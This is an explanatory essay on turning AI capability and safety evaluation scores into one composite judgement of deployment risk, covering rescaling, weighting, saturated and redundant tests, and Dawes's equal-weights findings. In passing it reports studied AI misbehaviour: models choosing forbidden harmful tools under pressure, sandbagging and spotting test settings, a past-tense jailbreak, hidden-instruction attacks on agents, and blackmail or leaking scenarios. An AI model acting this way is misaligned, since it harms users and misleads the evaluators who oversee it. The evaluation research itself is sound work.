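# Combining capability and safety evaluation scores into one judgement of deployment risk

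## What the scores measure and what a release decision needs

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and sometimes outside testers run many evaluations on it. Some are like exams, with biology questions or programming tasks. Others measure conduct, such as how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. The results are separate numbers on different scales, and someone has to use them to decide whether to release the model and, if so, to whom and with what precautions.

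A release decision can be based on a composite score, a single number calculated from several evaluation scores by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is to average them. People without a written rule still combine the results, by discussion or gut feeling, but a written rule at least lets others check the reasoning. How well the composite indicates the harm a release will cause depends on what goes into it.

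### Kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things, when it tries. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions, is a typical example. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a programming model, compares several models with human experts on this test. The experts scored 22%. Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7%, Llama 4 Maverick 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b 40.7%, each with a margin of error of about eight points either way. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score does not rule it out, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods. A better prompt or an extra tool might have brought the ability out.

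Other tests measure what researchers usually call propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated jobs in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, with two tools for each job. Either tool was supposed to finish the job, but one was harmful, and the instructions explicitly warned the model against using it. The safe tool then kept returning errors, while messages put the model under pressure from, for example, a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on an aggregate measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool. That score doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situations so that the safe tool would fail. The score also depends on details of the test. For OpenAI's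 o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool was given an innocuous name, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

Other tests assess safeguards, the protective measures around a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The usual method is red-teaming. Testers try to get past the restrictions and obtain information that the model should withhold, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to AI safety evaluations. The score might be the share of attempts that succeed.

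Safety evaluations test how a model tends to behave and how its safeguards perform, but usage of the term varies. CSET also applies it to capability tests, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) classes attempts to break a model's refusals as capability evaluations. For anyone combining scores, what a test recorded matters more than its label.

Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was largely decoupled from its propensity for harmful choices, which makes a score for one a poor substitute for a score for the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly reports that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendencies such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. A composite of capability scores alone therefore omits information about a model's tendencies, and adding more capability tests will not supply it.

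### Deployment risk

Deployment risk is the probability and severity of the harm to expect if a developer releases a model in a specified way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Deployment risk is hard to work out from test scores because it depends on how the model is released.

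Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos goes only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the previous pair, in which Fable handed certain risky requests to a weaker model and Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos. A capability evaluation of the model without safeguards gives one result for both products. Their deployment risks presumably differ, and it isn't obvious which is larger, because Mythos has fewer safeguards but also fewer users, whom Anthropic has vetted.

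Tools matter as much as access. A model that can only describe a software flaw is less dangerous than the same model with a network connection and permission to run code. An improvement that looks modest on a general benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models) may matter in a particular setting, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), and a system may gain new tools after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. Researchers call the tools and resources available to a model its affordances. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI, requires companies to consider affordances as a source of risk alongside capabilities and propensities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Users' purposes also affect the risk. The same answer about fasting might suit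 a healthy adult but harm somebody with an eating disorder.

Some evaluations come closer to measuring the effect of a release. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference in their success measures what the model added. Such studies are noisy. CSET cites one by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. The study dates from January 2024, so its finding is weak evidence about current models, but noise is a problem for any study of this design. Even an uplift study measures only a proxy for real harm, because participants don't carry out the attack.

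A composite score for deployment risk therefore has to describe a release, not just a model. Fable and Mythos need separate scores, and a score has to be recalculated when a release gets a new set of tools or a wider group of users.

### Weights and some statistical terms

To add up scores from different tests, one first has to put them on a common scale. Standardising does this: subtract from each score the average over all the models tested, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models spread around that average. A standardised score of 1.5 then means one and a half standard deviations above the average model, whichever test it came from. Let $z_1, \dots, z_k$ be the standardised scores of one release, all turned so that higher means more dangerous. The most familiar composite is the weighted sum

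$$C = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k,$$

in which the weight $w_j$ sets how much test $j$ counts.

With equal weights, every test counts the same. Expert weights come from people's judgement of how much each score matters. Fitted weights come from data, which must include an outcome for the composite to predict, such as the rate of misbehaviour after release, and a set of models whose outcomes have already been measured. The standard fitting method is regression, which in its basic form finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes across all the models.

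Correlation and rank correlation describe how well a composite does. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Rank correlation is the same measure applied to the figures' positions (lowest, second lowest and so on), so it ignores how far apart the figures are.

### Three questions for one number

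People may want a composite score to tell them which of two models is riskier, how large the risk is, or whether a model crosses a cut-off, which is a score that triggers a consequence such as added safeguards or no release. A method can rank models well but do badly on the other two questions.

Suppose that three models have composite scores of 40, 50 and 60, and that their true chances of causing a serious accident within a year are 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%. The composite ranks the models perfectly, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation is also high, at 0.87. But the composite rises by ten points at each step, while the risk first doubles and then grows 25-fold. Anyone who infers the size of the risk from the score will therefore badly misjudge the most dangerous model.

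Now suppose the developer adds safeguards at 55 and above, and a flaw in the testing lowers all three scores by ten points. The order stays the same, but the most dangerous model now scores 50, so it falls below the cut-off and gets no safeguards. Standardising the scores doesn't prevent this kind of error, because it subtracts the average of the models tested. If a whole generation of models becomes more dangerous together, the average standardised score is still zero. A cut-off therefore needs a scale fixed to something outside the group of models tested.

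The virology results show the same thing with real numbers. gpt-oss-120b ranks first, and its margin of error overlaps only slightly with those of the other two models. If the cut-off is the experts' score of 22%, gpt-oss-120b is clearly above it, but Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick may not be, because their margins of error extend below 22%. We can't infer the size of the risk from the test, because nobody knows how much additional harm corresponds to a score 18.7 points above the experts'.

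It can also be easier to determine which side of the cut-off a model falls on. If every model scores far below the cut-off, a composite that ranks them poorly will still place them all on the correct side. A company can also act on a cut-off without estimating how large the risk is. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

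### Rare harms and few models

Only fitted weights are based on a record of what happened, but that record is thin because severe harms are rare and few developers build frontier models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for such models in 2025. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code assume that its duties apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

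We can learn little from such a record. Suppose 20 models are released, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. If there is none, the outcome measure is zero for every model, and regression gives every test a weight of zero, as though no test had any bearing on catastrophe. The clean record is also only weak reassurance, because 20 releases without a catastrophe are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a risk of almost 14% per release.

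Milder misbehaviour is common enough to count, so researchers can fit weights to it, but they then have to assume that the weights which predict small harms also predict large ones. This might be true only for some harms. The small number of models also limits the fit, however many incidents researchers count. With 20 models and 19 tests, a regression that also fits a constant can reproduce the past record exactly even if the test scores are random noise, and in that case its predictions for the next model would be worthless. Successive models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated ones would. Equal weights and expert weights are therefore worth considering seriously, even if one objects to them in principle.

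### The evaluation gap

No choice of weights helps if the scores have little to do with how a system behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They give several reasons for the gap, based on research published before December 2025.

Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. A model can find a shortcut through a multiple-choice question, or its training data may have contained the answers. Other tests may measure their subject well enough but miss how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their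 benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. If two models score nearly the same on every test, any reasonable weights will give them nearly the same composite, so a different test is needed to tell them apart. No set of tests covers every way in which a model can fail. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

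Scores can be too high or too low, so a fixed correction to the composite would not repair the errors. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a good deal of human effort before a real project could use it. For dangerous abilities, the worry is that scores will be too low. In experiments, models have sometimes scored below their real ability (known as sandbagging), and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A dangerous capability could then go unnoticed until after release.

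Developers can check to some extent whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks how often the model explicitly says it is in a test, and compares the rate in safety evaluations with the rate in real traffic. A high rate in the evaluations suggests that the test scenarios look contrived and that the model's behaviour in them may not carry over to real use. The report notes that a low rate is weaker evidence, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

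## Putting scores on one scale and finding those that repeat each other

The weighted sum described above adds up standardised scores, on which a higher number always means more danger. Evaluators need to convert raw test results into this form, and how they do this can change which release looks riskier. They also need to check how much the tests overlap, because an average over three tests of nearly the same thing counts that thing three times.

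One set of real results shows most of these difficulties. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents (models that act through software tools) on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. In InjecAgent, the testers hide instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether the agent follows them. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks that take several steps. AgentDojo also uses hidden instructions, but only five models have results on it, so the main comparisons use the 18 models with results on the other three tests.

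### Pointing every score towards danger

AgentHarm's raw score is the share of a harmful task that the agent completes, so a high score already means danger. If a test instead gives the share of attacks that a model resisted, subtracting that score from 1 gives the share that succeeded.

For capability tests, it is less obvious whether a higher score should count as more risk or less. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if people use them maliciously. A programming score could therefore have a plus sign in a composite for misuse risk and a minus sign in one for accident risk. A single composite for both risks has to give the score one sign, which is a good reason to calculate a separate composite for each.

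Safety scores can be ambiguous too. AgentHarm gives the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the lowest harm score of the 18 models (0.11), but we can't tell from that score whether it refused the tasks or failed at them. In R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

It also helps to know what score a useless strategy would get. R-Judge's official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of the unsafe records that it catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score would be

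$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690.$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the safe records, scored only 0.702. Rescaling can't fix this, because it leaves the models in the same order. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives 0.5 to a model that always gives the same answer, and would be better to use in a composite.

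### Three ways to rescale

A z-score is a standardised score. The 18 models' AgentHarm harm scores average 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.20. GPT-4o scored 0.53, so its z-score is about 0.5.

Min-max rescaling instead sets the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. The AgentHarm scores run from 0.11 to 0.76, so GPT-4o's score of 0.53 becomes (0.53 − 0.11)/(0.76 − 0.11), or 0.65. Another option is to divide each model's score by that of a chosen reference model. GPT-4o's harm score is 2.8 times Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.19, but only 1.3 times GPT-4.1's score of 0.40.

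All three results depend on which other models are in the comparison. With all 18 models, GPT-4.1 is 0.19 standard deviations safer than average. Without the three Mistral models, which had some of the highest harm scores, it is 0.12 standard deviations more dangerous than average, although its own result hasn't changed. Min-max rescaling is even more sensitive, because the two extreme models set the whole scale. If we added a model that completed every harmful task, GPT-4o's score would drop from 0.65 to 0.47. The scores of the original 18 models would also move closer together, so AgentHarm would have less influence over their order in a composite.

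A developer can avoid much of this by choosing a set of comparison models once, recording the average and standard deviation of their scores, and using those figures for every later model. The average z-score can then rise if a new generation is more dangerous. The original set still affects the z-scores, but it doesn't change from one release to the next.

### Grades relative to a reference system

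*AILuminate* (2025) describes a reference-based grading scheme for a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark gives each system one overall grade, which depends on the share of the system's responses that violate the benchmark's standard. The grade is intended to help nontechnical people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy the system.

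| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference share |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference share |

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard. Every grade except Excellent depends on the reference, so these grades are hard to compare across years. Suppose 3% of a system's responses are violating. If the reference is 4%, the ratio is 0.75 and the grade is Good. If the reference later improves to 1%, the ratio becomes 3 and the grade falls to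 Poor, although the system is as safe as before. A system can also earn a Good in a year when every accessible system is bad.

The boundaries between the grades are also a matter of judgement. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a system with 3.5 times the reference share fell into the second-worst band, but it would now fall into the worst.

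Dividing by a reference system's result reduces some errors. MLCommons uses an automated judge that tends to label acceptable responses as violating, which inflates the share of violating responses for both the tested system and the reference. The ratio is therefore less distorted than the raw figure, but the remaining error can still span several grades. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the same grades and reference system for ordinary prompts and attacks, so that users can compare a system's two grades directly.

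### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found this problem in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages results from five benchmarks. Four of the five include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of those four, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

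The effect of saturated tests depends on how one rescales the scores. In a plain average of raw pass rates, they hardly affect the ranking, but they make bad results on other tests look milder. A model that passes 93% of each of three saturated tests and 67% of HarmBench averages 86.5%. If its HarmBench result falls by 20 points, the average falls by only five points.

Standardising creates the opposite problem, because it stretches small differences on a saturated test until they count as much as large differences on other tests. Suppose models average 98% on a 100-question test, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. One more wrong answer then lowers a model's score by half a standard deviation, as much as losing ten points would on a test with a standard deviation of 20. For a model with a true pass rate of 98%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 points,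 which would account for about half the variance in the scores.

Saturation can also make tests look less alike than they are. Wang and colleagues measured how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. With one jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't separate those 11. When the researchers averaged scores over three prompts, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm scores, adjusted for general knowledge, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

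One remedy is to discard individual questions rather than whole tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats a question as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answer it correctly. It estimates each model's capability from the remaining questions but keeps the difficulty values calculated from the full set, so the results stay on a common scale.

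A saturated test may be the most important one for deciding whether models cross a risk cut-off. If every model passes a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can't help rank them, but the result may be a reason to add safeguards to all of them. It makes sense to drop such a test from the composite score and report its result separately.

### How many tests are there really?

To find tests that repeat each other, evaluators usually start with a correlation matrix, a table of the correlation between each pair of tests across the models. A model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

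Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparisons that span a long period show higher correlations. Among the few models being considered for release in any given month, scores on the same tests might correlate much less.

We can turn a correlation into an effective number of tests. Take $k$ standardised scores and suppose that every pair has correlation $r$. Each score has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and the variance of their average is

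$$\frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

The average of $m$ uncorrelated scores would have variance $1/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Five tests with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair therefore count as about 1.2 tests. With a correlation of 0.22, they count as about 2.7. More tests of the same kind add little, since $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 when the correlation is 0.8. If the pairs have different correlations, $r$ is their average.

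Principal component analysis is another way to answer the same question. It finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most (the first principal component) and calculates its share of the total variation. When all the correlations are equal and positive, this share is exactly $1/m$. Ren and colleagues applied the method to 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and the average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.675. By either figure, the 12 benchmarks counted as about 1.4 tests.

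*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, contains further evidence that scores repeat each other. It ranks models on different benchmarks from those Epoch AI uses, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.84 across 74 models.

A high effective number isn't always good, since five columns of random numbers would count as about five tests without measuring risk. Repetition can help, because an average of several noisy tests of one ability is more precise than any of them alone. High correlations also make the choice of weights matter less, as the next section explains. Repetition becomes a problem when a composite mixes repeated tests with tests of something else.

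### Double counting

Suppose a composite gives equal weight to four tests, three of which are near-copies of a capability test. Write $c$ for the capability score and $s$ for the score on the remaining safety test, both turned towards danger. The composite is

$$C = \frac{c + c + c + s}{4} = 0.75c + 0.25s.$$

Each test has a weight of 25%, but three of the four measure capability, so capability has a total weight of 75%. Its effect on the ranking is even larger. If the capability score $c$ and the safety score $s$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the composite is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, and capability contributes 90% of it.

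A highly capable model that behaves well ($c = 1$, $s = -1$) gets a composite score of 0.5, while a much weaker model that behaves badly ($c = -1$, $s = 1$) gets −0.5. If we average the three capability tests first and then average the result with the safety test, both models score 0. A developer may have good reasons to give capability three-quarters of the weight, but it should choose that weight deliberately rather than let it depend on how many capability benchmarks happened to be available.

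Averaging scores within groups of tests before combining them prevents double counting only if the tests that repeat each other are in the same group. A test's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs in, as the safety results below show. A correlation matrix of the scores is a better guide if it covers enough models.

### Capability on a single scale

Scores on different capability tests are so closely correlated that one number can reasonably summarise them. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all 41, so a simple average would make a model tested only on the hard ones look weaker than it is.

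Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's capability index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models in that range, but worse far outside it, where its scores are all close to 0% or 100%.

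Two tests can be compared even if no model took both, provided that some of the models that took them also took a third test. If models A and B both took that third test, their scores on it show which is more capable. Their results on the other two then indicate how hard each of those is. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of capability. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

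*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an earlier version by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores covered about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the method still reproduced them fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The capability estimates also tracked the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, which was not part of the data. On a held-out group of models, the estimates reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

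Despite this success, the index doesn't measure danger. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports that one dimension dominates the scores, and calls what remains "Claudiness". Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. An evaluator who looked only at the index might therefore underestimate a model trained mainly for virology.

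The index gives most influence to benchmarks that fit the common pattern, and its calculation takes no account of harm. If one test measured a dangerous skill unrelated to general capability, the method would treat most of its results as noise. The same is true of a composite that takes its weights from the first principal component.

The scale is arbitrary, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. A time horizon has a unit that people understand, such as hours of human work, while an index value of 160 only means "halfway again beyond GPT-5, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Defining the scale by two named models is still better than using a group average, because the values can rise as models improve.

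### When a safety test measures capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured the same thing as capability benchmarks. They set the sign of each safety score so that higher meant safer, standardised the scores, and used the first principal component of the 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. They were concerned about what they called "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

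About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. Other safety scores tended to fall as capability rose. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67) and somewhat more vulnerable to three sets of jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43). On a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, where a higher score meant less knowledge, the correlation was −0.88.

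The models in that study, such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are several generations old, so the individual figures may no longer hold. The procedure is still a sensible check before adding a safety test to a composite score.

Suppose we average ETHICS with the biological weapons test, after adjusting both so that a higher score means more danger. A more capable model looks safer on the first and more dangerous on the second, so the two scores largely cancel. A weak model and a strong one could then get the same composite score, although the strong one knows far more about biological weapons. Its better knowledge of moral norms does little to reduce that danger, because someone who wants a weapon can use the information regardless of what the model knows about ethics.

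The effective number of tests is misleading when scores have a strong negative correlation. For two tests with a correlation of −0.82, the formula gives 11. The average of the two scores varies as little as the average of 11 independent tests would, but only because the two scores offset each other. In such cases, evaluators should look at the pairs of tests instead of the effective number.

### Do safety tests agree with each other?

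Wang and colleagues' results for agents suggest that safety tests repeat each other much less than capability tests do. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. (The R-Judge score used here is the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.) Across these three tests and two knowledge tests, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. If a developer uses only one safety test, its ranking of models will therefore depend on which test it picks. Mistral Large, for example, followed hidden instructions in only 19% of its valid InjecAgent runs but had one of the two highest harm scores on AgentHarm.

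Random error in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain why the three tests rank the models differently. When Wang and colleagues split each test in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. The tests measure different behaviour, and there was little reason to expect that models which recognise dangerous actions would also refuse to perform them.

The study also shows that correlations from a small group of models can easily be misleading. With the first seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising risks accurately and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, it was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and in a quarter of the draws the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, removing one developer's models could move the correlation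 anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39. A company that compares a new model with six predecessors doesn't have enough data to decide which safety tests are redundant.

The researchers next compared the scores with results from outside the four tests. Their measure of capability was the average of two standardised knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. It had a correlation of 0.60 with success on 40 simulated retail tasks and −0.44 with safe behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge therefore tended to behave worse in those scenarios. If both relationships held generally, a high capability score would be a sign both that a model is useful and that it might behave unsafely.

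The second relationship is doubtful, however. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.22. Capability may have no consistent relation to this kind of misbehaviour. That would still be a reason to keep the two separate in a composite, because we could not then infer a model's conduct from its capability score.

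One pair of safety tests did agree after adjusting for capability. Safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The adjustment removes the part of each ranking that can be predicted from the knowledge tests, and the correlation is calculated on what is left. Their agreement makes sense, since both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. By the formula above, two tests with a correlation of 0.72 count as about 1.2 tests, so a composite with equal weights for AgentHarm, the jailbreak test and R-Judge would count harmful compliance nearly twice.

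Wang and colleagues describe all these analyses as exploratory. They planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, ran each model once on each test, and had no data on harm after release. They asked whether one safety score could replace another but did not test a composite of several.

### Several behaviours inside one score

Repetition and disagreement also occur within a single benchmark. Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench, the only refusal test in HELM Safety that still separated the models well. They asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results of 81 models on 398 items.

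The researchers also applied item response theory to individual prompts. A one-dimensional version gives each model a single refusal ability, while a multidimensional version gives it several, for example one for direct requests, one for requests embedded in a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted each version to 80% of the responses, used it to predict the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a method assigns a higher probability to what happened.

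The basic one-dimensional version had a log-loss of 0.470, and the best one-dimensional version had 0.322. The three dimensions just described lowered it to 0.258, and seven dimensions, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, gave 0.255. The best one-dimensional version gave the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of 72%, and the three-dimensional version gave them 77%. This improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five random splits that the researchers tried.

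Much of the difference came from copyright. Stewart and colleagues note that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training. The copyright dimension correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two dimensions, while direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79 with each other. Even without the copyright items, two dimensions predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better).

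So HarmBench measures more than one dimension, but the dimensions overlap a good deal. If we put the average of the three correlations into the formula, the three dimensions count as about 1.3 tests. The actual scores would probably count as somewhat more, because they contain random error that the estimated dimensions leave out. The single HarmBench score may be good enough for a rough ranking of models by how often they refuse.

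An overall refusal score is less suitable for comparing developers on particular prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability, 13 items still showed a difference between the companies. When they matched the models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one did. Most of the apparent differences could therefore have come from mixing unlike items, although the researchers don't rule out real differences between the companies. Their results also depend on the two language models that judged the responses, a strict definition of a pass, and a set of models, many of them from the same few developers.

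For deployment risk, the mix of items matters more than the exact number of dimensions. Of HarmBench's 398 items, 100 are on copyright and 56 are on chemical or biological harm, so a plain average gives these categories 25% and 14% of the weight. Few people would choose those weights for a decision about catastrophic misuse. A developer could score the 56 chemical and biological items separately, but the result would be noisier. At a pass rate of 67%, the standard error from the choice of items is about six percentage points with 56 items and a little over two with all 398.

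## Why equal weights often do nearly as well as the best weights

Poor weights may not make a combined score much worse, even when they are as hard to defend as those in a plain average of HarmBench's items. In the 1970s, several psychologists studied other kinds of prediction, such as which students would get good grades, and found that the choice of weights often made little difference. Equal weights predicted almost as well as the best possible weights, and sometimes better than weights fitted to data. These results hold only under certain conditions, which scores from AI evaluations don't always meet.

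### The original comparisons

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. The first used 11 personality scores to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. In the second and third, two different groups of human judges predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures, such as aptitude tests and peer ratings. The fourth used three measures to predict how teachers at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. In the fifth, a laboratory exercise, people estimated values that the experimenters had calculated for ellipses from their size, shape and shade of grey.

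The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
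| Teachers' ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the "new cases" column, the researchers fitted the weights to some of the people and tested them on others. In the "same cases" column, they fitted and tested the weights on the same data, which gives the highest correlation any weighted sum could reach on it.

Dawes and Corrigan set the sign of each random weight so that the measure pointed towards the outcome, then drew its size by chance, 10,000 times for each dataset. On average, these weights did at least as well as the human judges in every row. Dawes had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random linear models were superior to real judges. Equal weights did even better than random ones, because averaging many sets of random weights gives roughly equal weights, and the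 errors of the individual sets partly cancel.

Equal weights also predicted grades and teachers' ratings better than fitted weights did, but they did clearly worse on the psychiatric patients. The number of cases probably explains much of this difference. There were 78 patients for every personality score but only nine students for every measure used to predict grades. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they predict better than equal weights. The rule is rough, since equal weights still predicted teachers' ratings better even though the half of the sample used for fitting had about 18 students per measure. Under this rule, fitted weights for a composite of five AI evaluations would need 75 to 100 models with a measured outcome.

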